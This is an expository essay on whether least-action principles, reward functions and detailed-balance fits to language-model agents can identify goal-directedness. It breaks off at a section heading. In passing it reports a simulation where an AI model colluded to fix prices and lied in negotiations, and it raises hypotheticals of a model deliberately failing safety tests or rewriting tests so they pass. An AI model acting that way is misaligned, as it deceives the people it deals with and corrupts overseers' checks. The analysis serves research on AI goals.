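# Can Physics Tell Us When an AI System Has Goals? Least Action, Teleonomy, Dissipative Adaptation and the Free Energy Principle

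## What the question asks and what an answer must do

Something is goal-directed if it acts so as to bring about some outcome, as a person does when walking to a shop for milk. Philosophers and biologists have long argued about what else is goal-directed and what goal-directedness consists in, and the answer now matters in practice to the people who build and test AI systems.

Teleology explains a thing or process by the end it serves, and many scientists distrust it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* lists the reasons that the biologist Ernst Mayr gave in 1988 for the continuing controversy, including that such explanations seem to require a special life force or backwards causation. For example, the food that a bacterium will reach in a minute cannot be what turns its motors now. Most accounts since Darwin try to ground talk of ends in ordinary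 facts about the system or its history, whereas many nineteenth-century writers appealed to God. Several theories from physics and biology attempt this without assuming that any mind is involved. Each suggests a criterion for deciding whether, or how far, a system is goal-directed.

### Three systems that head for an end

Release a ball on the inside of a bowl and it rolls to the bottom, overshoots, rolls back and eventually rests there. Its state at any moment is its position and its velocity, since those two, with the laws of motion, fix everything that happens to it next. The sequence of its states is its trajectory. Near the bottom the motion obeys

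m·a = −k·x − c·v

where x is the distance from the bottom, v the velocity, a the acceleration and m the mass; k depends on gravity and the curve of the bowl, and c on friction. The ball's energy, ½mv² + ½kx², then drains away at the rate c·v² until the ball lies still. That resting state is an attractor: a set of states (here only one) towards which a system moves from a wider set of starting states. The wider set is the attractor's basin. For this ball the basin takes in every position inside the rim, with any starting push too weak to send the ball over the edge.

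The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* finds food by swimming straight for a while (a run), then spinning into a roughly random new direction (a tumble). In a uniform liquid, a run lasts about a second on average and a tumble about a tenth of a second, according to *Run-and-tumble particles learning chemotaxis*. *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* (Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo, 2010) describes how the cell uses these movements to search. A chain of proteins compares the current concentration of an attractive chemical with that of a moment ago. If the concentration is rising, the cell keeps running; otherwise it tumbles. Runs towards the source therefore last longer, and the cell drifts towards it, although nothing in the mechanism stores the source's location.

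Suppose a language model, a neural network that produces text, is fixing a bug in a program. It opens the files that look relevant, runs the tests, changes a line, and keeps editing and testing until the tests pass. If it starts from a different file, it will often arrive at much the same repair.

All three systems reach the same end from many starting points. *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms* calls this property equifinality and requires it for goal-directedness. It roughly means having an attractor with a wide basin. If this were the only requirement, the ball would count as goal-directed. The paper adds that the system must choose its direction, or appear to, unlike a leaf that goes wherever the wind blows. It is not obvious that this excludes the ball. The bowl could be said to steer the ball from outside, but if the ball, bowl and Earth are counted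 as a single system, there is no outside cause.

Correction looks more promising. *What does it mean to be an agent?* defines a goal as a stable end state that a system reaches and keeps by changing its own component processes to compensate for disturbances. The bacterium does something similar, because the change in concentration alters how its motors work. A ball also returns after someone pushes it aside, but without any change in how its parts work.

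Levin and Resnik (2026), in *Mind Everywhere*, require at least some persistence and plasticity. The system must keep working towards the goal despite difficulties, be able to reach it from different starting points, and be open to having the goal changed. They count a thermostat as having both and a chunk of granite as having neither. Read literally, these conditions are arguably met by the ball too. It returns after every push, and tilting the bowl moves its resting place about as easily as turning a dial resets a thermostat. Levin and Resnik ascribe to more significant agents a loop that takes a measurement, compares it with a set value and acts to reduce the difference. The ball lacks this loop, and the theories differ on whether it is essential or only common among the systems that people find interesting.

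### Policy, utility and reward

Unlike the ball, some systems have options, and researchers describe them with terms from reinforcement learning, a family of training methods in which a system tries things and receives scores. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies these terms to a grid world, a board of squares, some of which are walls and one of which is the goal. The state is the square where the agent stands, and its possible actions are moving up, down, left or right. Its policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. Following the policy from a starting square produces a trajectory, just as releasing the ball does.

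A policy records what a system does. A utility function scores outcomes, and so can express what the system might be doing it for. In reinforcement learning the scores come step by step, as rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and the utility of a whole trajectory is usually their discounted sum:

U = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If the agent earns 1 for reaching the goal square, where the run ends, and 0 for everything else, the policy with the highest expected U takes a shortest path.

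We can calculate the best policy from a utility function, at least on a small board. Inferring the utility function from the policy is harder, because many utility functions share a best policy. The shortest path is still best if the agent gets a utility of 2 for arriving, or loses a little utility with each step. Someone who watches the agent take that path learns something about its goal, but not exactly what it is.

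### Training process, trained network and running agent

A neural network consists of layers of simple calculating nodes, and its weights are the strengths of the connections between them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that developers begin with pre-training, in which the network processes billions or trillions of examples while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's mistakes. For a language model, the task is to predict what comes next in a document. Post-training then refines the model, partly by reinforcement learning, which gives positive feedback for desirable outputs and negative feedback for undesirable ones. To turn the finished model into an AI agent, developers add scaffolding, which is software that supplies tools such as a memory, a web browser and a computer interface, and lets the model plan and act over many steps.

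Someone who calls "the AI" goal-directed could mean any of three things here. The training process has a state of its own, the full list of weights, and in the simplest version each step changes it by the rule

new weights = old weights − η × (slope of the error)

with η a small number. The weights move downhill in error rather as the ball moves downhill in the bowl. The trained network, by contrast, has stopped moving. Its weights stay fixed, text goes in, and probabilities for the next piece of text come out; in other words, it is a policy, and any goal it has must be a disposition to act in certain ways once something sets it to work. The running agent does move. Its trajectory consists of files opened, tests run and lines changed, and its state includes whatever is in its memory and on the disk.

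These are easy to confuse, and the confusion usually starts with reward. Developers use reward during training to set the network's weights, and in ordinary use nothing computes it any more. That training rewarded working code does not establish that the network pursues working code, let alone that it pursues reward.

Even the running agent may be the wrong thing to examine for goals. *The Persona Selection Model*, by Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of the AI company Anthropic, distinguishes the network from the Assistant, the character whose lines the network produces in a conversation. On one view, the network is like a neutral simulation engine, and any goals belong to the character. On the opposite view, the network has goals of its own and only plays the character. The paper reports a simulation in which the model Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to run a business for maximum profit, colluded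 with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations. These methods came from the model rather than its instructions, but that leaves open whether the pursuit of profit belonged to the network, to the character or only to the combination of model and prompt. Marks and colleagues do not claim to settle this, and they concede that goal-directed behaviour has no well-established definition.

The answer matters for AI safety because a system may face conditions that its developers haven't tested. When its surroundings change, a system that only has a habit will probably blunder, but one that pursues a goal may find another route to it, including one that nobody thought to forbid. Tests of behaviour can miss this difference because, as Arghal and colleagues point out, a system with the wrong goals could behave well, or deliberately fail a safety test, whenever that served those goals. *Measuring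 Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) also cites concern about harm from AI as one reason for proposing a formal measure.

### Five tests for a criterion

A criterion for goal-directedness has to exclude some systems. If it admits a block of granite along with a thermostat, then calling the thermostat goal-directed conveys nothing about it. A criterion can easily fail in this way, because with enough freedom in choosing the utility function, one can assign any system an as-if goal, a goal that merely fits its behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, imagine a stone in a maze with a piece of cheese. The stone cannot move, so it does as well at reaching the cheese as any stone could, and a careless definition will class it as maximally goal-directed.

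The criterion must also identify which goal the system has. The goal of *E. coli* could be food or certain chemical signals. In 1969 the biologist Julius Adler showed that the cells are attracted to some chemicals they cannot digest and not to some they digest readily, which favours the signals. Egbert and colleagues cite later findings that point the other way. Other researchers saw *E. coli* swim towards glycerol, one of the foods Adler had found unattractive. In a different species, *Azospirillum brasilense*, blocking the digestion of an attractant abolishes the attraction to it, so "food" seems a better name for the goal there.

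Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that such questions have a final answer, for example whether a mouse in a maze wants this cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. They conclude that no measure of goal-directedness is objective, because each one measures only how well some formal model fits the system. They are probably right that finer distinctions never run out, but the experiments on bacteria show that we can separate at least some candidates by creating conditions in which two goals that usually coincide require different behaviour. A criterion is good enough to use if it can do that for the candidates people care about. For the language model, one such pair of goals is "repair the program" and "make the tests pass".

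An answer must allow a system to have a goal and fail to reach it. In Levin and Resnik's example, a human embryo has the goal of forming a child even if it spontaneously aborts. This rules out the cybernetician Stafford Beer's slogan that "the purpose of the system is what a system does", which *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms* adopts. In *Suicidal chemotaxis in bacteria*, Oliveira, Wheeler and colleagues (2022) tracked thousands of *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* cells on surfaces with a gradient of antibiotic. Cells moved towards the antibiotic, and many, as *The type IV pilus steering committee* recounts, gathered where it was strongest and died. By Beer's slogan these cells succeeded, but *Reconfigurable Microfluidic Circuits for Isolating and Retrieving Cells of Interest* offers a different reading, in which the cells have evolved to advance on competitors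 that release toxins, and the counter-attack is futile when there is no competitor to reach. To call the behaviour a failure, one must identify the goal from something other than where the cells end up.

Applying the same test to AI agents raises a practical problem, because an agent may have a goal but lack the ability to reach it. Arghal and colleagues found that language-model agents, including the most advanced ones, did poorly in grid worlds they could see only in part, and often backtracked for no reason. They therefore showed their agent the whole grid, to make it easier to tell whether it lacked ability or lacked a goal.

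To be useful for AI, a criterion must be computable from things researchers can obtain: a network's weights, its activations (the numbers its nodes produce while it runs) or its behaviour. "Does the network really care about the bug?" fails because it gives researchers nothing to measure. Even having the weights may not be enough. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 very simple networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a second program to tell from the raw weights which task a network had learnt. The program did no better than chance. They infer that networks do not encode goals directly. That seems too strong a conclusion to draw from one kind of small network, particularly as testing each network on both tasks would ordinarily reveal which one it had learnt. Still, the result suggests that a goal may be much harder to read from weights than from behaviour.

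Lastly, a criterion should let us predict behaviour in new conditions. A mouse that has always found cheese at the left end of a maze may have the goal of reaching cheese or only a habit of turning left, and moving the cheese to the right end shows which. Similarly, suppose that the language model has only ever been able to make the tests pass by repairing the program. Its record fits both the goal of producing a working program and the goal of passing the tests. If it is then given a project in which it can edit the tests, it should leave them unchanged if it has the first goal and rewrite them whenever that is quicker if it has the second. With a useful criterion, the developers could predict which it would do before handing over the project.

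## A thrown ball: the principle of least action

One candidate for a theory of goals comes from mechanics, and on its face it gives a goal to everything that moves. The principle of least action compares the path an object really takes between two points with the other paths that would join the same points in the same time. For each path one can calculate a number, the physical action:

S = ∫ (K − V) dt

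K is kinetic energy, the energy of motion. V is potential energy, which for a ball grows with its height. The integral adds up the difference between them from start to finish. According to the principle, the real path makes S stationary, meaning that a very small change to the path leaves S the same to a first approximation. Height is stationary in this way at the bottom of a valley, on a summit, and at the top of a mountain pass, where the ground rises in some directions and falls in others. In the simplest cases S is at a minimum, like height at the bottom of a valley, which is why the principle is called "least" action.

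### The physical action of a throw

Throw a 1 kg ball straight up so that it leaves the ground and returns after 2 seconds, and take gravity to be 10 metres per second per second. Its height after t seconds is 10t − 5t², which peaks at 5 metres. Now compare this with the paths

y = a(10t − 5t²)

where the number a stretches or squashes the throw. All of them leave the ground and return at the right times. The ball's speed on such a path is a(10 − 10t), so K = 50a²(1 − t)² and V = 10y = a(100t − 50t²). Over the 2 seconds K adds up to 33.3a² and V to 66.7a, which gives

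S = 33.3a² − 66.7a

The action S is 0 both for a ball that stays on the ground (a = 0) and for one that rises to 10 metres (a = 2). It is −25 for peaks of 2.5 and 7.5 metres. The real path (a = 1) has the lowest value, −33.3. Richard Feynman's *A special lecture* (1963) explains this as a compromise: going higher lowers S, because V is subtracted, but a ball that goes too high has to move very fast to get back in time, which raises S.

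The same result holds for paths of any shape. Add to the real path a small deviation η(t) that is zero at both ends. To first order, S changes by ∫ (m·y′·η′ − V′(y)·η) dt, where the dash on y and η means the rate of change in time and V′(y) is the slope of V with height. Integrating by parts turns this into

−∫ (m·y″ + V′(y))·η dt

This must be zero for every η, including one that is zero except around a single moment, so the bracket must be zero at every moment. Hence m·y″ = −V′(y), which is Newton's law that mass times acceleration equals force. For the thrown ball, the only remaining term is ½∫ (η′)² dt. It can't be negative, so no path at all has a lower S than the real one.

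### Nature's expenses

People first saw purpose in such a principle when it was applied to light. Pierre de Fermat opened a letter of 1 January 1662, *Fermat a C. de la Chambre*, by offering to end a long quarrel with Descartes about refraction, the bending of light as it passes from air into water. Fermat proposed that light takes the path of least time. A lifeguard who runs faster than they swim will reach a drowning person soonest by running further along the beach, and light, which is slower in water, likewise travels further in the air. In another letter, printed in the *Œuvres de Fermat*, Fermat stated the underlying principle that nature always acts by the shortest ways. Claude Clerselier, a defender of Descartes, replied in 1662 that this was a moral principle and not a physical one, since nature acts without foresight or choice. He also asked why nature should save time rather than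 distance, when the straight line is shorter.

In the 1740s Pierre Maupertuis extended the idea from light to the whole of mechanics. His version of the physical action was ∫ m·v ds, mass times speed added up along the distance travelled. He called it "the true expense of Nature", which nature keeps as small as possible. Leonhard Euler, who had found much the same principle independently, supported this interpretation. Within about ten years the interpretation faced serious problems. In *Mathematizing Metaphysics*, Veldman (2023) argues that it failed because of the attempt to express it mathematically, not because of experiments or a general distaste for final causes.

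Maupertuis thought nature was sparing with action, the sum of m·v times each short distance along a path. Each short distance is speed times a short time, so action is also ∫ m·v² dt, the running total of m·v², which Leibniz held that nature conserves. Patrick d'Arcy asked whether nature was saving this quantity or conserving it. D'Arcy and Jean d'Alembert also pointed to concave mirrors. If the mirror curves sharply enough, light reflects at a point that makes its path longer than reflection at neighbouring points would. A principle about paths also doesn't apply to a balanced lever, which doesn't move, so Maupertuis wrote separate versions for levers and for collisions. Euler tried to prove two of the versions equivalent. His proof assumed that nature intends to be sparing, and it gave the physical action with its sign reversed, so he had to add that the difference between a maximum and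 a minimum is of no consequence in nature.

Veldman concedes that a determined metaphysician could have answered any one of these objections, for instance by supposing that nature merely prefers minima, but answering all of them at once was much harder. After 1753 Euler more or less stopped defending the purposive reading, and in 1788 Joseph-Louis Lagrange called the principle a simple result of the laws of mechanics. Maupertuis's theory therefore fails, but the modern principle needs separate consideration because it avoids several of the objections by using K − V and requiring only that the action be stationary.

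### Does the ball aim at anything?

Newton's law gives the same parabola from the ball's position and speed at each moment, without using where the ball will end up. *A special lecture* explains how a statement about a whole path can also be a rule for each instant. If the whole path has the least S, every short piece of it must too, because otherwise replacing that piece with a better one would lower the total. Over a very short piece, all that matters is how steeply V changes, and that slope is the force, so the ball needs no foresight to follow the path.

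This means we don't need purpose to explain the motion, but it doesn't show that purpose is absent. Because the two descriptions are equivalent, physicists can also start from the whole path, and some have preferred to. Leibniz thought Fermat's derivation of refraction was better than Descartes's mechanical one, and Max Planck ranked least action among the highest laws of physics.

A more serious problem is that the person doing the calculation chooses the end point. The example assumed that the ball returns to the ground after 2 seconds. If the calculation ends after 1 second instead, the same throw is the path of least physical action to a point 5 metres up. The ball would then be "aiming" at every point on its path, so the principle does not single out any of them as a goal. If a gust pushes the ball off course, it does nothing to get back, and its new path also satisfies the principle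 once V includes the gust. The ball therefore has no way to fail, unlike an embryo, which can fail to become a child.

Glick (2023), in *The principle of least action and teleological explanation in physics*, similarly concludes that if the ball has an end in the philosophers' sense, that end isn't the final state. The only remaining candidate is the stationary value of S, which is a feature of the ball's entire history rather than something it could reach.

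Perhaps the ball's goal, then, is to keep S low. An oscillator shows why this won't do. Take the ball in the bowl from the previous section, remove the friction, and let it weigh 1 kg and swing back and forth once every 2 seconds. One thing it can really do is lie still at the bottom, in which case S = 0. Compare that with an imaginary path on which it moves out to a small distance b and back again during a time D, following x = b·sin(πt/D). Working out the integral gives

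S = ¼·b²·D·(π²/D² − π²)

When D is half a second, this comes to +3.7b², so lying still has the lower S. When D is one and a half seconds, it comes to −2.1b², so the imaginary path has the lower S. A faster wobble, out to one side and then to the other in the same time, gives +2.9b². Lying still is therefore now a saddle point, where some changes to the path lower S and others raise it.

The change comes at half a period, which here is 1 second. *Condition for minimal Harmonic Oscillator Action* (2021) proves that the real path of any such oscillator is guaranteed to have the least S if and only if it is followed for less than half a period. Gray and Taylor (2007), in *When action is not least*, treat a particle moving along a line under more general forces. S is a minimum over any short enough stretch of the path, and in most potentials that do not change with time, it becomes a saddle point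 if the stretch is long enough. It is never a true maximum, since adding wiggles to the path can always raise it. Glick and many earlier writers, including Lagrange, wrote as though it could be, but Glick's point still holds because a saddle point is not the best value by any obvious standard. It would also be strange for the ball to have a goal for the first second and lose it just because someone watched for longer.

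Friction had to be left out because the principle, expressed as K − V, covers only conservative systems, whose forces all come from a potential energy. *A special lecture* notes that friction disappears from the description if one follows every molecule involved. But that description no longer shows a ball coming to rest, only energy spreading out among the molecules of the ball, bowl and air. Without friction, the ball never settles. The principle therefore leaves out the behaviour that made the ball look goal-directed, which is that it ends up at the bottom wherever it starts.

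### Adding up every path

Quantum mechanics offers an account of where the principle comes from. In Feynman's formulation, one calculates the chance that a particle gets from one point to another by adding up a contribution from every path between them. Each contribution is a complex number proportional to

e^(iS/ħ)

which one can picture as an arrow of fixed length pointing in a direction set by S/ħ. Planck's constant ħ is about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. For the thrown ball, changing a from 1 to 1.1 changes S by a third of a joule-second and so turns the arrow through some 3 × 10³³ radians. Neighbouring paths in that region have arrows pointing every which way, and they cancel. Near a = 1, where S is stationary, the arrows line up and add. Within this family of throws, the ones that stay roughly in line differ from the real path by about two parts in 10¹⁸, far less than the width of a proton.

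The philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem argued in 2018 that this derivation "completely defeats the teleological interpretation". Glick disagrees at nearly every step. Glick objects that the derivation is exact only in the limit where ħ is zero, and ħ is not zero. Even if two theories agree in a limit, we can't tell from that which explains the other. Glick adds that the "paths" run through an abstract space of configurations, so they interfere like ripples on a pond only metaphorically at best, and Feynman seems to have regarded them as a device for getting predictions. Glick is right that the derivation falls short of a causal mechanism, but it may be enough for the question of goals. All the arrows have the same length, so the sum favours no path in advance. One can also do the sum for any end point, and it gives the chance of arriving there without singling out any end point as the goal.

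Glick's own view is that least action explains by constraint, a notion from the philosopher Marc Lange. The standard example is the conservation of energy, which explains why nobody has built a perpetual motion machine. The explanation is a limit on what any mechanism could do, not an earlier cause. A real constraint, unlike a coincidence, should be resilient, meaning that we would expect it to hold even if the detailed laws of motion were different. Least action arguably meets this test, since it survived the move from Newton's mechanics to Einstein's. Such explanations are not causal, and they are not teleological in the ordinary sense either, because they name no final state that is good for the system. Glick leaves open a looser sense of teleology that would include them. Even in that sense, least action can't be used to distinguish a ball from a bacterium, because it constrains everything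 that moves.

### A principle for every law, a reward for every policy

There is a more general problem. Suppose that a system's state x changes by some law x′ = f(x). The state may be one number or a very long list, and f may be any reasonably smooth rule. Introduce a second quantity λ(t), free to vary, and form

J = ∫ λ·(x′ − f(x)) dt

We now require J to be stationary, with the starting state fixed and the final state free. A small change μ(t) in λ changes J by ∫ μ·(x′ − f(x)) dt. This must be zero for every μ, so x′ = f(x) at every moment, which is the law. Making a small change in x and integrating by parts as before gives λ′ = −f′(x)·λ, with λ = 0 at the end because the final state is free. The solution is λ = 0 throughout, which adds no condition on x.

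Every law of the form x′ = f(x) therefore has a variational principle. Requiring a true minimum does not rule any of them out, because ∫ (x′ − f(x))² dt is zero on a path that obeys the law and positive on one that does not. A block of granite that stays where it is obeys x′ = 0, so it has such a principle. So does the ball with friction, if its state includes both position and velocity. A computer moves in steps, so a sum replaces the integral, and the result then covers a trained language model, the same network with random weights before training, and a pocket calculator. Since all of these have a variational principle, having one is useless as a test for whether a network has goals.

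Wolfram Science's *Teleology* makes the same point without algebra, saying that whenever a physical system satisfies an implicit equation, one can view the constraint as some kind of purpose. This point also challenges Glick's appeal to resilience, because the more freely one can choose the quantity to make stationary, the more changes of law the principle can accommodate and the less it rules out. *A special lecture* says that in relativity the right formula is no longer K − V, and that physicists have to find it by a kind of trial and error. The free energy principle also describes systems as following paths of least action, and researchers have fitted an action principle to language models, but in both cases any conclusion about goals needs more support than the existence of the principle.

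The same thing happens with agents. Pay an agent a reward of 1 at every step, whatever it does. With later rewards discounted by γ, every policy then earns

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

so every policy is optimal, including one that walks into the same wall for ever. If that seems too cheap because the policy has to share first place, pay 1 for each move that the policy would make and 0 for any other. Following it still earns 1/(1 − γ), and an agent that departs from it in any situation it actually meets earns less. A policy that picks its moves at random needs a slightly different scheme, with a penalty for using any probabilities other than its own. Either way, from the bare fact that a system maximizes some utility function, nothing follows about what it will do.

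In an early exchange on the web forum LessWrong, one participant argued that saying a planet wants to minimize its action is as arbitrary as saying it wants to be a whale, because nothing singles out one of the many equivalent formulations of physical law as the planet's preference. Silas Barta asked why "want" should apply to people but not to planets, since people obey physics just as strictly. Barta also suggested that physics at least rules out the whale, since the planet could not take even the first step towards becoming one. The reply was that wanting the impossible makes sense, because an unexpected opportunity sometimes makes it possible. That seems the stronger argument. A prisoner who wants to leave will go through the door when somebody unlocks it. Nobody has described a comparable opportunity for a planet that wants to be a whale, or for one that wants a stationary S.

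### What would put the content back

A utility function does rule out some behaviour if one writes it down before looking at what the agent does. Take an empty five-by-five board with the goal in one corner. An agent that makes one fixed move (up, down, left or right) from each of the other 24 squares has 4²⁴ possible policies, about 280 trillion. Two moves are equally good from 16 of the squares, and only one is best from the other 8, so 2¹⁶ = 65,536 policies take a shortest route from every square, or about one in 4.3 billion. Finding that an agent follows one of them is therefore informative. Finding that it is optimal for a constant reward is not, because every policy is.

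Often, though, nobody knows the goal in advance, and the aim is to find it. One could then allow any utility function, as long as it is simple. Listing a policy on this board move by move takes 48 bits, or yes-or-no choices. Naming the goal square takes about 5 bits, and specifying which of the equally good moves the agent makes takes 16 more, so the total is about 21, less than half the length of the list. A reward for following the policy doesn't shorten the description, because stating the reward means listing the policy. The constant reward takes almost no bits to state, but specifying the policy still takes all 48.

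This restriction is sensible but imperfect. Describing an agent that moves up from every square takes only 2 bits, fewer than describing any goal would, so the method classes the behaviour as a habit. That may be wrong if the agent is heading for something beyond the top of the board. The length of a description also depends on the language used. "Be helpful" is two words of English, but defining it in terms of a language model's inputs and outputs would take many more. A test that changes the agent's surroundings, such as moving the mouse's cheese, depends less on the choice of language.

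The physical action of the thrown ball does fairly well by these standards. K − V is a short formula, physicists settled on it long before this throw, and it predicts what the ball will do under new forces. The action therefore has real content, but it doesn't distinguish systems with goals from systems without them. The planets satisfy it too, as do the molecules of a swimming bacterium, to the extent that classical mechanics describes them. To separate the bacterium from the ball, a utility function has to measure something that a system can fail to achieve while obeying every law of physics, as a bacterium can fail to find food.

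## Language models in a word game: a least-action principle fitted to trained networks

Song, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Detailed balance in large language model-driven agents*, fitted a principle of least action to language models. They counted how often an agent moves from one state to another and used the counts to assign each state a number, called its potential. The agent tends to move to states with lower potential. They suggest that language models may generate outputs using an implicitly learnt potential rather than learnt sets of rules and strategies. A potential that is lowest at the states an agent heads for looks much like a goal, and researchers can measure it from a trained network's outputs alone.

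### Fitting a potential

Song and colleagues treat the agent as a Markov chain, a system whose present state fixes the probabilities of its next one. The state is whatever the agent saves between one call to the model and the next, such as a word or a formula. The model reads the saved state f and writes a new state g with probability T(f→g). The potential V is then the set of heights that minimizes

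S = average over f of Σ T(f→g)·exp(−β(V(f) − V(g))/2)

where the sum runs over the states g that can follow f. The constant β only sets the units of V, so we can take it to be 1. A step downhill adds less to S than an equally probable step uphill, so S is smallest when common destinations are low and the states that lead to them are high.

Song and colleagues call S the action, but they hold the observed steps fixed and compare different potentials, whereas with the physical action of a thrown ball, V is fixed and one compares different paths. Almost any chain has some V that minimizes S, much as every law of motion has a variational principle, so finding one means little. A more informative test is whether the chain obeys detailed balance, which means that in the long run each transition is as frequent as its reverse.

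Consider a chain with three states:

| Step | Probability | Reverse step | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.4 | B to A | 0.2 |
| B to C | 0.3 | C to B | 0.1 |
| C to A | 0.1 | A to C | 0.6 |

With any remaining probability it stays where it is. The probability of going round the loop from A to B to C and back to A is 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.012. The other way round it is 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2, also 0.012. When the two products agree for every loop, the chain obeys detailed balance and there is a potential such that, for every pair of states,

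ln [T(f→g) / T(g→f)] = V(f) − V(g)

In the example, A is ln 2 = 0.69 above B, and B is ln 3 = 1.10 above C. The two differences add up to 1.79, which matches the height of A above C given directly by ln (0.6/0.1). These heights also minimize S. If the probability of going from A to C were 0.2 instead of 0.6, A would have to be both 1.79 and 0.69 above C. S would still have a minimum, but no potential could satisfy the equation, and the chain would circulate, going from A to B to C and back to A more often than the reverse.

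In the long run the original chain spends one ninth of its time in A, two ninths in B and six ninths in C. The negative logarithms of these shares differ by 0.69 and 1.10, just as the heights do. The same match holds for any chain that obeys detailed balance, so a state has a low potential exactly when the chain spends a lot of time there.

### The word game

In the main experiment, each letter has a value from A = 1 to Z = 26. The model receives a word whose letters add up to 100 and must produce another. Song and colleagues ran 20,000 generations for each of three models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 5 different valid words, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced 13, and GPT-5 Nano produced 645.

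Claude nearly always went to ATTITUDE, including all 3,500 times it started from PERSONAL. From ATTITUDE, only 62 of 3,542 attempts gave a different valid word, and 31 of those were PERSONAL. PERSONAL's potential is therefore ln(3542/31) ≈ 4.7 higher than ATTITUDE's. Claude never moved to BUZZY, one of the starting words, so BUZZY's potential is too high to measure.

Claude's results can't test detailed balance, however. Every pair of words that it moved between in both directions includes ATTITUDE, so the pairs form a star with no loops. For a chain without loops, some potential always fits exactly, whatever the counts. GPT-5 Nano's results do provide a test, because it moved among hundreds of words. Song and colleagues found 140 triplets of words for which they could compare the two directions around a loop, and the results were consistent with detailed balance.

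They also checked whether the convergence on ATTITUDE depended on the starting words. They ran the agent for ten steps from each of 100 new ones, including meaningless strings such as ZZXX and TTTTT whose letters add up to 100. Claude reached ATTITUDE from 89 of them, after 2.3 steps on average, and Gemini from 99, usually in a single step. ATTITUDE is therefore close to an attractor with a very wide basin, although Gemini then spent almost half its time on DISCIPLINE.

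### The formula-fitting agent and the controls

A second agent searches for a formula that fits a set of measurements. It gives a language model a description of the data and one earlier formula, and asks for new formulas, which a separate program scores. The agent used ten models. Song and colleagues set it to pick earlier formulas almost at random, so that good scores would not steer the search. They recorded 50,228 transitions among 7,484 formulas. In the fitted potential, 69.56% of the high-probability transitions went downhill. Minimizing S favours potentials in which common transitions go downhill, so this result is less impressive than it sounds.

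The stronger evidence is how closely differences in V match the logarithms of the transition ratios, as detailed balance requires. Song and colleagues measured this by the correlation r, which is 1 for a perfect straight-line relationship. They compared each r with a floor, found by scrambling the transitions' destinations and refitting V, and a ceiling, found by simulating equally sparse data from a chain that obeys detailed balance exactly.

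| Task | Pairs of states | r | Floor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting formulas | 1,317 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Word game, GPT-5 Nano | 329 | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Five-letter words starting with S | 240 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| Numbers whose digits add up to 15 | 15 | 0.79 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Words whose letters add up to a multiple of 10 | 7 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Random strings, GPT-5 Nano | 455 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.86 |
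| Random strings, Qwen2.5 | 172 | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.95 |

In the last two tasks the model predicts a whole number, and a program turns that number into a random string, which becomes the next state. The model cannot interpret these states, and the agents fail the test, so the method does not find detailed balance everywhere. The results with 7 and 15 pairs add little, but the formula-fitting result is strong. The results for the two larger word tasks are also well above their floors but below their ceilings, which is why Song and colleagues write of a tendency towards detailed balance.

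The test leaves out most of the observed pairs of states, because it counts a pair only if the agent moved between the two states in both directions. In the formula-fitting data, it includes 1,317 pairs and leaves out 18,935 with transitions in only one direction. In the word game, it includes 329 and leaves out 8,805. Most of the one-way pairs rest on a single observation, and they are mostly compatible with the fitted potential. But they can give only a limit on the ratio, so r describes only the pairs that the agent is known to cross both ways. Song and colleagues also drop states with only one recorded transition. When they tested only formulas with at least 50 recorded transitions each, r was still 0.82, down from 0.92, which suggests that poor sampling doesn't explain the result.

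For the formula-fitting agent, they also drop steps in which the state stays the same. This doesn't affect whether a chain obeys detailed balance, but it can change the potential greatly. In the three-state example, A and B end up with equal potential and C is only 0.18 lower, since C's potential was low mainly because the chain tended to stay there. If an agent reached its goal and stayed there, dropping those steps would likewise remove much of the evidence for the goal.

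### Is the low point a goal?

Even if the tendency towards detailed balance is real, it doesn't follow that the agents have goals, because a gas at equilibrium also obeys detailed balance and has no goals. In a sealed column of air at an even temperature, molecules are densest near the floor, where their potential energy is lowest, yet at every height as many cross upwards as downwards. If someone pumps extra air in at the top, some of it sinks until the balance returns. Song and colleagues use a similar, apt comparison with molecular flow to explain how an agent can drift towards lower potential and obey detailed balance at the same time.

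The word game shows how different a potential can be from a goal. Nobody set ATTITUDE as a target; the instructions asked for any other word whose letters add up to 100. Every state in the chain meets that condition, so differences in potential cannot reflect it. A popular motivational saying is based on the letters of ATTITUDE adding up to 100, so the models probably met the answer many times in training. Their convergence on it would then be a habit of recall. Showing that it was more than recall would require an obstacle. For instance, the model could be given a tool that can change the scoring rule so that ATTITUDE no longer counts, or restore the old rule. If the rule had been changed, a model with the goal of reaching ATTITUDE should use the tool to restore it, while a model that merely recalls the word should not.

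With the formulas, the known target is to fit the data. The potential shows which formulas the models tend to write, but Song and colleagues say that formulas with a low potential need not fit the data better. They advise strengthening the agent's tendency to move toward lower potential while the fits are poor and weakening it once they are good, because by then the models' own direction no longer matches the one that would improve the fit.

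The potential depends on more than a network's weights. The formula-fitting potential describes a mixture of ten models with a particular prompt. Song and colleagues calculate that if the agent generated several candidates at each step and accepted only one that appeared at least n times, the potential would become roughly n times as steep. The agent would then look much more determined, even with the same weights.

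The most serious problem is that a potential can't represent an agent's failure to reach its goal. If an agent keeps trying to reach a state but rarely gets there, that state will have a high potential, because V depends only on where the agent goes. In the experiment with 100 starting words, only 15.7% of Claude's outputs were valid. If the invalid outputs counted as one state, Claude would have produced that state more often than any other, but it would be absurd to call it the goal. Inferring the goal from V therefore repeats the mistake in Beer's slogan that the purpose of a system is what it does.

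### Biologists look for the opposite

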